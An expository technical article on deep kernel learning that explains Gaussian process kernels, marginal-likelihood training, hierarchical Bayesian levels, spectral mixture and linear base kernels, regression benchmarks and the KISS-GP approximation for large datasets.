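# Deep kernel learning as a hierarchical Bayesian approach to uncertainty in neural networks

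## Gaussian processes, kernels and levels of a Bayesian model

Deep kernel learning (DKL) combines a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions come with error bars. The network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a short list of numbers, and the Gaussian process makes its prediction from that list. Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) introduced the name in *Deep Kernel Learning*. Patacchiola, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Meta-Learning for the Few-Shot Setting via Deep Kernels*, applied the same method to large collections of tasks, each with only a handful of labelled examples. They treated the collection as a hierarchical Bayesian model and concluded that this approach could replace the complex routines of meta-learning (training a system to pick up new tasks quickly) without loss of accuracy.

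Researchers add a Gaussian process to a neural network to represent uncertainty in its predictions. An ordinary network returns a prediction for any input, even one unlike its training data, and gives no reliable sign of when that prediction is a guess. A classifier outputs probabilities, but these may not match how often it is right. Researchers call this match calibration and often measure miscalibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted confidence and observed accuracy. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, described ordinary networks as overconfident, which was the usual view at the time. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) qualifies that view. It compared image classifiers on corrupted photographs and found that older networks became markedly more overconfident, while current ones moved only slightly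 in that direction. One of the current networks, ConvNeXt, stayed underconfident throughout.

Temperature scaling, a common correction applied after training, rescales a classifier's confidence to fit held-out data. It works while new inputs resemble those data but can fail when they don't. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested it on networks pretrained on satellite images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy cloud corruption (0.400 before, 0.403 after). A Gaussian process fitted to the network's features roughly halved the overconfidence at comparable accuracy, but considerable error remained.

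### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcomes themselves. If a thermometer's readings vary randomly by half a degree, taking more readings won't reduce that variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as having no readings from a neighbouring valley, and more data could remove it. A forecast of a reading there should allow for both.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the model. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature of each input can reduce uncertainty that previously looked aleatoric. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) therefore defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that the chosen modelling framework treats as irreducible. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource, such as more data or a richer class of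 models.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to the common assumption that more data of the same sort will reduce epistemic uncertainty. Suppose all the training data come from place 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. At place 1, the label equals a hidden bit that has no influence at place 0. The uncertainty about place 1 is entirely epistemic, since anyone who knew the bit would have none. Yet a million more observations at place 0 would leave this uncertainty unchanged, while a single observation at place 1 would remove it. Defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data can reduce therefore works only if "more data" includes data from other places.

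### The kernel

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, that is, they follow a multivariate normal distribution. The standard textbook is Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), whose chapter *Regression* derives the equations below. A mean function and a kernel specify the GP completely. The mean is usually zero, which leaves the kernel to do the work. It gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs:

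$$k(x,x') = \mathrm{cov}\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

If the covariance is high, an observation at $x$ is informative about the function at $x'$. If it is zero, the observation is no help there. The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the squared exponential:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The length-scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance over which the function can change much. Function values at inputs one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61, which falls to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.01 at three. The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far the function typically varies from its mean. A third parameter, the noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, describes the measurements rather than the function. Each observed target is $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise with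 variance $\sigma_n^2$. Most authors call all three "hyperparameters"; here the term is "kernel parameters", which includes the noise variance.

This kernel depends on its inputs only through the distance between them. The distance between the pixel values of two photographs is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing, so DKL measures the distance between the outputs of a neural network instead.

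### Predictions and their cost

Suppose there are $n$ training inputs with targets $\mathbf{y}$. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ the list of kernel values between a new input $x_*$ and each training input, and $I$ the identity matrix. The prediction for $f(x_*)$ is Gaussian, with mean and variance

$$\bar f_* = \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

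$$\mathbb{V}[f_*] = k(x_*,x_*) - \mathbf{k}_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed targets. The vector $\mathbf{k}_*$ gives more weight to training points similar to $x_*$, and the inverse matrix gives less weight to points that are noisy or that largely repeat one another. The first term of the variance is the uncertainty before any data are observed, which for the RBF kernel is $\sigma_f^2$ everywhere, and the second is the amount by which the training data reduce it.

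For example, with one training point, $\sigma_f^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_n^2 = 0.01$, the variance at the training input falls from 1 to about 0.01. One length-scale away it is 0.64. Three length-scales away it is within 0.1% of 1, and the mean has returned almost to zero. People want a GP's error bars to widen back to their prior width like this far from the data.

To predict a new measurement instead of the underlying function, one adds $\sigma_n^2$ to the variance. If the kernel is right, $\mathbb{V}[f_*]$ is the epistemic part of the total and $\sigma_n^2$ is the aleatoric part. This condition matters because the targets $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the variance formula and can influence the error bars only through the choice of kernel parameters. Once those parameters are fixed, the error bars depend only on where the training inputs lie, so even very surprising targets do not widen them.

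Exact inference requires a lot of computation. The usual algorithm computes the matrix's Cholesky factor (a triangular matrix that, multiplied by its own transpose, gives the original) instead of inverting the matrix directly. This takes about $n^3/6$ operations, so doubling the data multiplies the work by eight. Storage grows as $n^2$. Each new input then takes on the order of $n$ operations for the mean and $n^2$ for the variance. Rasmussen and Williams give an example with 44,484 training points from a robot arm, for which $K$ has nearly two billion entries; they used an approximation built from 4,096 of the points instead. Training adds more computation, because every change to the kernel parameters changes $K$ and requires a new factorisation.

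### Choosing kernel parameters without a validation set

Nothing so far fixes the values of $\ell$, $\sigma_f^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$. The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed targets after averaging over all functions the GP allows. Writing $\theta$ for the kernel parameters, its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta) = \underbrace{-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}}_{\text{data fit}} \; \underbrace{-\,\tfrac12 \log\lvert K+\sigma_n^2 I\rvert}_{\text{complexity}} \; - \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

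The data-fit term is strongly negative when the targets form a pattern that the kernel makes unlikely. The complexity term contains a determinant, which measures how widely the GP spreads its probability over possible datasets. A short length-scale allows almost any wiggly curve, so each particular dataset gets only a thin share. Two noise-free observations one unit apart, with $\sigma_f^2 = 1$, are enough to show the trade:

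| Length-scale | Complexity term | Data fit, targets 1 and 1 | Data fit, targets 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.13 | −0.51 | −18.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | −0.62 | −2.54 |
| 1/3 | 0.00 | −0.99 | −1.01 |

When the targets are equal, the longest length-scale has the highest total. When they are opposite, the shortest has the highest total and the longest has by far the lowest, because a slowly varying function is very unlikely to drop by two within a third of a length-scale.

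The same thing happens with a larger dataset. Rasmussen and Williams drew data from a GP with length-scale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and refitted the other parameters. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, because the curve could bend to meet every point. With a length-scale of 3, it rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values than for either of these fits. The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty changed with the length-scale, although the data stayed the same.

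Choosing $\theta$ to maximise this quantity is called type-II maximum likelihood, or empirical Bayes. The formula is differentiable, so a gradient method can replace a grid search. However, Williams (2006) warns in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* that there can be several local optima, each corresponding to a different interpretation of the data.

Why does this not simply reward the closest fit? By the chain rule of probability,

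$$\log p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\theta),$$

so the score is a sum of predictions, each for a point that the model has not yet used. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, turned this into an exact equivalence. Leave-$p$-out cross-validation holds out every possible set of $p$ points in turn, predicts them from the rest and averages the scores. Add up those averages for $p = 1$ to $n$, scoring by log predictive probability, and the total is the log marginal likelihood. A separate validation set is unnecessary because the formula already covers all $2^n - 1$ possible held-out sets.

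The marginal likelihood also includes some unhelpful predictions. A tenth of its terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data, and these depend heavily on the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. Fong and Holmes generated 100 points from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a moderate prior on the coefficients, the line scored highest (−156.3, against −158.8 for the constant). With a very vague prior, the line's score dropped to −160.8 and the constant scored highest, even though the data came from a line. Williams also expects cross-validation to be more robust when the model's assumptions are false. The marginal likelihood still generally works well for the handful of parameters in an ordinary kernel, as Ober and colleagues accept, but they object to using it for kernels that contain a whole neural network.

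### Levels of the model, and which ones DKL averages over

In a hierarchical model, the quantities of interest themselves come from a distribution with unknown parameters. Gelman, Carlin and colleagues use the example of a set of hospitals in *Hierarchical models*. Each hospital has its own parameter, drawn from a common population distribution. Data from every hospital help to estimate that distribution, which in turn informs the estimate for each hospital.

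GPs fit this pattern. At the lower level are the function values, given the kernel parameters. At the upper level are the kernel parameters, given a prior. With many tasks, each task $t$ has a function $f_t$ of its own, and all the functions come from one GP with shared parameters:

$$p(\theta)\prod_{t} p(f_t\mid\theta)\,p(\mathbf{y}_t\mid f_t).$$

There are two ways to handle an unknown at either level. One is to integrate over it, averaging the predictions from all its possible values, weighted by their probability given the data. The other is to pick the single best value and predict as if it were certain. Only integration includes the uncertainty about that unknown in the final error bar.

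MacKay, in *Hyperparameters*, shows that fixing a parameter at its best value, instead of integrating over it, is a good approximation when predictions barely change as the parameter moves across its own error bar. This tends to hold when many well-measured quantities bear on the parameter. The choice of which level to fix also matters. In his example, four objects have measured values 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the true values come from a Gaussian of unknown spread. Integrating over the true values and maximising over the spread gives estimates of 2.8, −2.8, 2.5 and −2.5, each with an error of 0.9. Adding four unmeasured objects leaves these estimates unchanged, as it should. But integrating over the spread and maximising over the eight true values reduces the first estimate from 2.8 to 0.04, with an error of only 0.11. The example supports integrating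 over the many poorly determined quantities and maximising over the few that the data determine well.

DKL integrates over the function values, exactly so for regression with Gaussian noise, using the formulas above. It picks single best values for everything else. Wilson and colleagues set the kernel parameters and all the network's weights together by maximising the marginal likelihood. The many-task version of Patacchiola and colleagues integrates over a separate function for each task, multiplies the resulting marginal likelihoods, and maximises the product over the shared parameters and weights. They argue that they need not integrate over these shared quantities because the tasks together hold enough data to determine them, even if each task is tiny. By MacKay's standard, that argument is reasonable for a length-scale but much harder to make for a neural network's weights, which are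 numerous and often poorly determined. Ober and colleagues call models of this sort only "somewhat Bayesian".

DKL's error bars are therefore conditional on one kernel. Young constructs a GP example where this would matter, with two kernels that agree exactly wherever the training data lie but have different signal variances at the point of interest. The two kernels can't be distinguished using data from the training region, and each further observation there slightly raises the expected epistemic uncertainty at the point of interest. A method that averaged over both kernels would reflect this ambiguity in its prediction, whereas type-II maximum likelihood selects one arbitrarily and reports only that kernel's variance.

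## How a neural network becomes part of a kernel

The kernel that DKL selects contains a whole neural network. Let $g(x,\mathbf{w})$ be the network's output for an input $x$, with $\mathbf{w}$ standing for all its weights. This output is a vector of features, and the network that computes it is the feature extractor. A base kernel $k$, such as the RBF kernel, then compares two inputs by their features:

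$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k\big(g(x,\mathbf{w}),\,g(x',\mathbf{w})\big).$$

The result is a deep kernel. A function is a valid kernel if the matrix of its values for any set of inputs has no negative eigenvalues, because a negative eigenvalue would give some weighted sum of function values a negative variance. The deep kernel's matrix for a set of photographs is the base kernel's matrix for their feature vectors, so the deep kernel is valid whenever the base kernel is. Calandra, Peters and colleagues (2014) relied on this fact in *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression*. The formulas for predictions, error bars and the marginal likelihood therefore stay the same, but the kernel has thousands or millions of parameters instead of a handful.

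### One training step

With $n$ training inputs and targets $\mathbf{y}$ as before, a training step goes as follows:

1. Run every input through the network to get its features, $\mathbf{z}_i = g(x_i,\mathbf{w})$.
2. Fill in the matrix $K$ of base-kernel values between all pairs of feature vectors, and add the noise: $C = K + \sigma_n^2 I$.
3. Compute the log marginal likelihood $\mathcal{L}$ from $C$ and $\mathbf{y}$.
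4. Work out how $\mathcal{L}$ changes with each weight and each base-kernel parameter, and move all of them a little in the direction that raises it.

The fourth item uses the chain rule. Writing $\theta$ for the base kernel's parameters, including the noise variance, Wilson and colleagues give the gradients as

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C}\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C}\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial g}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial \mathbf{w}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C} = \tfrac12\left(C^{-1}\mathbf{y}\mathbf{y}^\top C^{-1} - C^{-1}\right).$$

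The factor $\partial g/\partial\mathbf{w}$ comes from backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network. The rest comes from the GP. For an RBF base kernel with length-scale $\ell$, writing $D$ for the matrix $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial C$, the gradient for one input's features is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{z}_i} = -\frac{2}{\ell^2}\sum_j D_{ij}K_{ij}\,(\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j).$$

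The step pulls the features of inputs $i$ and $j$ together if $D_{ij}$ is positive and pushes them apart if it is negative. Inputs whose features lie many length-scales apart barely affect each other, since $K_{ij}$ is close to zero.

If two training points are one length-scale apart in feature space, with signal variance 1, noise variance 0.1, and both targets equal to 1, then $D_{12}$ is 0.53 and training moves their features closer together. If the targets are instead 1 and −1, $D_{12}$ is −1.69 and training moves the features apart. The complexity term of the marginal likelihood contributes +0.36 to both values, so it pulls the points together whatever their targets. Ober and colleagues attribute much of DKL's overfitting to this effect.

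An ordinary network's squared error is a sum with one term per example, so each example's gradient can be computed separately. In deep kernel learning, the inverse $C^{-1}$ makes the gradient for one photograph's features depend on every other photograph and its target. Exact training therefore needs the full dataset at every step, which is why large problems need approximations.

The length-scale $\ell$ is partly redundant in a deep kernel, because doubling both $\ell$ and all the network's features leaves every kernel value unchanged. In *From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore fix the length-scales at the start and let a final linear layer of the network do the scaling. Most users still train all the parameters together. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026)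 teaches this joint training using GPyTorch, a GP library that works with the deep-learning toolkit PyTorch.

### The error bars depend on distances between features

An example with a single training point shows how the network can change the error bars. The point has a target of 1, the base kernel is an RBF with unit variance and length-scale, and the noise variance is 0.1. For a test input at distance $d$ from the training point in feature space, the kernel value is $\kappa = e^{-d^2/2}$, the predicted mean is $\kappa/1.1$ and the variance is $1-\kappa^2/1.1$.

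At distance 2, the mean is 0.12 and the variance 0.98. The model has learned almost nothing about this input, so its prediction is close to the prior. If different network weights placed the same test input at distance 0.1, the mean would be 0.90 and the variance 0.10. The training data and test input are the same in both cases, and the GP formulas are exact in both.

The second prediction is better if the two inputs really are alike, but overconfident if they are not, because its variance depends on the distances between features. The marginal likelihood offers limited protection, since it depends on where the network places the training inputs, not on where it places unfamiliar ones. A network can map very different inputs to nearly the same features, a failure known as feature collapse. An RBF kernel applied directly to the inputs avoids this problem because training can rescale the distances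 between them but can't bring two distant inputs together while keeping their neighbours apart.

### Pretraining first, then joint training

Salakhutdinov and Hinton used this idea in 2007, before it was called deep kernel learning. Their paper, *Using Deep Belief Nets to Learn Covariance Kernels for Gaussian Processes*, placed an RBF kernel on the top layer of a network and derived the same gradient formulas. They did not expect a few labels to be enough to train millions of weights, so they first trained the network on unlabelled data as a deep belief network, a stack of layers that each learn to model the activity of the layer below. They then used the labels to adjust the weights slightly by maximizing the GP's marginal likelihood.

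One of their tasks was to predict the angle of a rotated face from a small image patch. The network had 2.8 million parameters and learned from 12,000 images, of which at most 1,000 had labels. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error size, in degrees.

| Labelled images | GP on pixels | GP on pretrained features | After adjusting the network |
|---|---|---|---|
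| 100 | 22.24 | 17.94 | 15.28 |
| 500 | 17.25 | 12.71 | 7.25 |
| 1,000 | 16.33 | 11.22 | 6.42 |

The adjusted network did better with 100 labels than the GP on pixels did with 1,000. Adjusting the network through the GP helped least when labels were scarcest, which is consistent with the number of labels limiting how much a network can learn this way.

Calandra and colleagues dropped the pretraining and trained the network and the GP together on the marginal likelihood. They argued that features learned without labels may not suit the regression task. Their clearest success was on a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which smooth kernels fit badly. With 100 training points and a network of six hidden units and two outputs, they reached a test RMSE of 0.02, compared with 0.58 for a GP with an RBF kernel. The network mapped inputs on either side of zero to points far apart, so the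 GP had only a smooth function to fit. On data from a walking robot, the gain was slight (0.19 against 0.20).

They also noticed that where training points were sparse near the jump, the model sometimes put the jump in slightly the wrong place. The network is a fixed mapping, so it places the jump at a single location and can't represent uncertainty about that location. *Active Learning for Manifold Gaussian Process Regression* (2025), which uses the same model to choose new data points, repeats the warning about overfitting near discontinuities.

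In 2015, Wilson and colleagues made joint training practical for large datasets with KISS-GP, an approximation whose computation grows linearly with the number of training points. They brought back pretraining, but with labels, first training the network alone on squared error, then fitting a GP to its top-level features, and finally training the network and GP together. On a rebuilt version of the face task, they could use all 12,000 labels and reached an RMSE of 6.07. This error was only about 5% lower than the 2007 result, despite twelve times as many labels, although the networks and the exact images differed.

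### The spectral mixture kernel

With an RBF base kernel, the correlation between two function values can only fall as their features move apart. Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, introduced a more flexible kernel, which Wilson and colleagues later used as a base kernel in DKL. It is still stationary, meaning that it depends only on the difference $\tau = x - x'$. According to Bochner's theorem, every continuous stationary kernel is the Fourier transform of a non-negative spectral density, which describes how much of the function's variation occurs at each frequency. The RBF kernel's density is one Gaussian bump centred on frequency zero. The spectral mixture kernel has $Q$ bumps, which can sit at any frequency. In one dimension, *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) writes it in a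 form equivalent to

$$k(\tau) = \sum_{q=1}^{Q} a_q \exp(-2\pi^2\sigma_q^2\tau^2)\cos(2\pi\mu_q\tau).$$

Each component is an RBF kernel with length-scale $1/(2\pi\sigma_q)$ multiplied by a cosine with period $1/\mu_q$, and $a_q$ sets its share of the total. For monthly data, a single component with a period of 12 months and $\sigma_q = 0.005$ gives a correlation of −0.98 at six months and 0.93 at twelve. An RBF kernel can't produce a negative correlation. With enough components, the mixture can approximate any continuous stationary kernel on a bounded range as closely as one likes.

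Wilson and Adams tested the spectral mixture kernel on carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, training on the first 200 months and forecasting the next 301. All the kernels fitted the training data about equally well, but only the spectral mixture kernel forecast the later readings accurately. Its 95% band contained the true readings for the whole 25 years. They had allowed the kernel ten components, and the complexity term of the marginal likelihood eliminated three of them.

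In a deep kernel, the network can warp the input space, so the overall kernel need not be stationary in the original inputs even if the base kernel is stationary in the features. Wilson and colleagues found that a flexible base kernel was still useful on the face images. The spectral mixture kernel learned a spectral density with two separate peaks. The RBF kernel, limited to a single peak at zero, stretched it across the whole range to reach the higher frequencies. A wide peak means a short length-scale, so the model treated much of the information in the features as noise.

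The extra flexibility also changes how to read the error bars. With an RBF base kernel, variance is always high for inputs whose features are far from all the training features. With a periodic component, variance can be low even a full period away from the data, as the Mauna Loa forecasts required. This low variance is justified only if the pattern continues.

### A linear base kernel gives Bayesian regression on the last layer

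The simplest base kernel is a multiple of the inner product of two feature vectors, $k(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}') = \sigma_\beta^2\,\mathbf{z}^\top\mathbf{z}'$. It leads to a familiar model. Let the final prediction be a weighted sum of $M$ features, $f(x) = \boldsymbol\beta^\top g(x,\mathbf{w})$, and give the weights $\boldsymbol\beta$ independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\beta^2$. Then

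$$\mathrm{cov}\big(f(x),f(x')\big) = g(x,\mathbf{w})^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol\beta\boldsymbol\beta^\top]\,g(x',\mathbf{w}) = \sigma_\beta^2\,g(x,\mathbf{w})^\top g(x',\mathbf{w}),$$

which is exactly the linear deep kernel. DKL with this base kernel is therefore Bayesian linear regression on the last layer of a network, often called the neural linear model. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, give its solution. If the rows of $\Phi$ are the feature vectors of the training inputs, the weights have a Gaussian posterior with covariance $V$ and mean $\mathbf{m}$:

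$$V^{-1} = \frac{1}{\sigma_\beta^2} I + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\Phi^\top\Phi, \qquad \mathbf{m} = \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}V\Phi^\top\mathbf{y}.$$

For a new input with features $\mathbf{z}_*$, the mean is $\mathbf{m}^\top\mathbf{z}_*$ and the epistemic variance is $\mathbf{z}_*^\top V\mathbf{z}_*$. The matrix to invert is $M \times M$ instead of $n \times n$. The Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting the sum of a simple matrix and a low-rank one, converts one form into the other. For a fixed number of features $M$, computation grows only linearly with the number of data points $n$. *Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (Stephenson, 2026) builds its method on this linear scaling and omits the separate base kernel that DKL usually adds.

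The saving makes the error bars less sensitive to distance from the training data. An RBF kernel corresponds to infinitely many basis functions, so finite data always leave some of them undetermined away from the training points. A linear kernel has only $M$ basis functions, and once the data have determined their weights, the model is confident wherever the features take moderate values, even with no training data nearby. The variance also depends on the direction and length of the feature vector rather than its distance from the training features. Ober and Rasmussen append a constant 1 to each feature vector as an intercept. If an unfamiliar input activates none of the other features, the epistemic variance is just the remaining uncertainty about that intercept.

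They tested the model on standard regression datasets and on versions with a stretch of the data removed from training, where a good model should become less certain. Some of their networks were trained in the ordinary way before the Bayesian last layer was added, and these failed badly in the gap on some datasets. They noted that ordinary training does not encourage a network to learn features that help with uncertainty away from the data. Training the features on the marginal likelihood, with a penalty on large weights, did even worse. The best version also integrated over the noise variance and tuned its prior with a careful search. All these versions used single values for the weights below the last layer, so the choice of base kernel does not resolve the main difficulty.

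In practice, the boundary between a linear and a richer base kernel is not sharp. Zhao and colleagues put a separate one-dimensional GP on each of 16 features and represent each GP by its values at seven grid points. This again gives a Bayesian last layer, but one that acts on fixed nonlinear functions of the features. The model approaches the exact GP model as the grid becomes finer.

### Regression accuracy in 2015 and since

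Wilson and colleagues compared DKL with plain GPs and plain networks on 16 regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. They trained on 90% of each dataset, tested on the rest and averaged the results over five splits. The plain network had the same architecture as DKL's feature extractor, which reduced each input to two features. The table shows the RMSE for seven of the datasets. "Best kernel" is the most accurate of several kernels for the plain GP.

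| Dataset | Size | GP, RBF | GP, best kernel | Plain network | DKL, RBF | DKL, spectral mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skillcraft | 3,338 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Parkinsons | 5,875 | 3.94 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Pumadyn | 8,192 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Kin40k | 40,000 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 1.64 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
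| CTslice | 53,500 | 7.13 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Electric | 2,049,280 | 0.230 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

DKL beat the RBF-kernel GP on every dataset, often by a wide margin. Its lead over the best GP kernel was smaller, and it lost on Parkinsons and Pumadyn. On Parkinsons, a spectral mixture kernel applied directly to the inputs reached an error of 0.00. The network reduced the 20 inputs to two features and may have discarded information that this kernel could use. The plain GPs were approximations, but Wilson and colleagues found that exact GPs with RBF kernels did about as well on datasets with fewer than 10,000 points.

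"Deep Kernel Learning" describes DKL as consistently better than the plain networks on all 16 datasets, but the two have the same rounded result on Skillcraft. The gain is large on Kin40k and modest on most others. DKL also started from the trained network and trained it further, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

All these figures measure the error of the mean prediction, and a model can have a low RMSE but useless error bars. Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that they had relied on RMSE until then, and examined uncertainty only in their last experiment, on a step function with many jumps. They plotted DKL's 95% band and judged it reasonable, but did not score it numerically.

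Zhao and colleagues later tested DKL on several of the same datasets and also reported the negative log predictive density, which penalises both wrong means and badly sized error bars. Lower is better. With 16 features, two versions of DKL that use inducing points had no consistent advantage over a plain network:

| Dataset | Plain network | DKL, standard inducing points | DKL, inducing points on a grid |
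|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 1.233 | 1.243 | 1.443 |
| Parkinsons | 3.503 | 4.606 | 2.745 |
| Kin40k | 0.752 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
| KEGG | 0.759 | 0.758 | 0.766 |

On Protein, the plain network was unstable and both DKL versions did far better. These comparisons come from a paper proposing a competing method, and the DKL versions had only 64 inducing points, so the approximation may partly explain DKL's poor results. But the same paper includes a small test of exact DKL, which does not use this approximation. The model was trained on 20 points between −7 and 7, and its predictions outside that range were biased and overconfident.

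### What each model averages over

DKL is one of several ways to combine Bayesian inference with layers of learned features. They differ mainly in which unknowns they integrate over.

A deep Gaussian process, introduced by Damianou and Lawrence (2012), in *Deep Gaussian Processes*, replaces the network with more GPs. The output of one GP becomes the input of the next. *Deep Sigma Point Processes* (2020) writes a two-layer version as

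$$p(\mathbf{y},\mathbf{f},G\mid X) = p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{f})\,p(\mathbf{f}\mid G)\,p(G\mid X),$$

where $G$ holds the features and $\mathbf{f}$ the final function values. The features are random here, with a distribution of their own, and a prediction should average over all of them. DKL keeps the first two factors and replaces the third with a single fixed value, $G = g(X,\mathbf{w})$. That substitution makes exact regression possible. Averaging over $G$ has no closed form, and as Calandra and colleagues point out, the resulting distribution over functions is no longer a GP.

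A full Bayesian neural network puts a prior on every weight and averages its predictions over the weights' possible values. This also requires approximations, and each prediction usually takes many passes through the network, whereas DKL needs one.

| Model | Integrates over | Picks single values for |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | nothing | all weights |
| Last-layer Bayesian regression | last-layer weights | all earlier weights |
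| DKL | the function from features to output | all network weights and kernel parameters |
| Deep GP | the functions at every layer | usually the kernel parameters |
| Full Bayesian network | all weights | usually the prior and noise variances |

In the step function example, a model that averaged over feature mappings could place the jump at many positions, and its error bars would widen across all of them. DKL places the jump at a single, wrong position and gives narrow error bars on both sides.

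Averaging over more unknowns helps only if the approximation is good. In Zhao and colleagues' small test, a two-layer deep GP avoided DKL's bias but was still overconfident outside the data. Ober and Rasmussen (2019) concluded that exact inference over some of a network's parameters can work better than approximate inference over all of them. But Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, recommended integrating over as many parameters as possible, after seeing severe overfitting when the parameters not integrated over were optimised on the marginal likelihood.

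## Approximations for large datasets and class labels

Ober and colleagues point out two main drawbacks of exact deep kernel learning. One is the amount of memory and computation it needs. With a million training inputs, the kernel matrix has a trillion entries, which take up about eight terabytes of memory, and factorising it takes more than $10^{17}$ operations at every training step.

The other is that the exact formulas need Gaussian noise. A Gaussian prior multiplied by a Gaussian likelihood gives another Gaussian, whose integral has a known formula. A class label such as "cat" is not a number plus noise. For two classes coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the usual approach passes the function value through a curve $\psi$ that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and treats the result as the probability of class $+1$. The marginal likelihood becomes

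$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid\theta) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} \psi(y_i f_i)\; \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}\mid \mathbf{0}, K)\; d\mathbf{f}.$$

This $n$-dimensional integral generally has no closed form. The distribution of $\mathbf{f}$ given the labels is also no longer Gaussian, so the earlier formulas for the mean and variance don't apply.

### KISS-GP: interpolating the kernel from a grid

KISS-GP addresses only the cost. Wilson and Nickisch (2015), in *Kernel Interpolation for Scalable Structured Gaussian Processes (KISS-GP)*, lay a regular grid of $m$ points over the input space and compute the kernel exactly only between grid points. They fill in all other values by interpolation:

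$$K \approx A\,K_{ZZ}\,A^\top,$$

where $K_{ZZ}$ is the kernel matrix of the grid points and each row of $A$ holds the interpolation weights for one training input.

On a grid at 0, 1, 2 and so on, linear interpolation for an input at 3.4 puts weight 0.6 on grid point 3 and 0.4 on grid point 4. Cubic interpolation, the usual choice, uses four neighbours, with weights −0.072, 0.696, 0.424 and −0.048 on points 2 to 5. For an RBF kernel with length-scale 2, the exact kernel value between 3.4 and 0 is 0.236. Cubic interpolation gives 0.238 and linear interpolation gives 0.249. The other weights in this input's row of $A$ are zero, so multiplying a vector by $A$ takes time proportional to $n$.

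The regular grid also speeds up computations with $K_{ZZ}$. On a one-dimensional grid, a stationary kernel gives a Toeplitz matrix, which has the same value along each diagonal. A fast Fourier transform can multiply this matrix by a vector in about $m\log m$ operations. On a grid with several dimensions, the matrix is a Kronecker product of one small matrix per dimension if the kernel is a product over dimensions, as the RBF kernel is. For example, the kernel matrix of a 100 × 100 grid has 100 million entries but can be stored as two 100 × 100 matrices. KISS-GP then computes $(K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$ with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only matrix-vector products. For a fixed grid, training time grows linearly with $n$.

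Wilson and Nickisch tested this on 10,000 points drawn from a GP with an intricate two-dimensional kernel. With 10,000 grid points, KISS-GP recovered the kernel closely in 2,400 seconds. An older inducing-point method was computationally limited to 100 inducing points, took 26,000 seconds and did not come near the true kernel.

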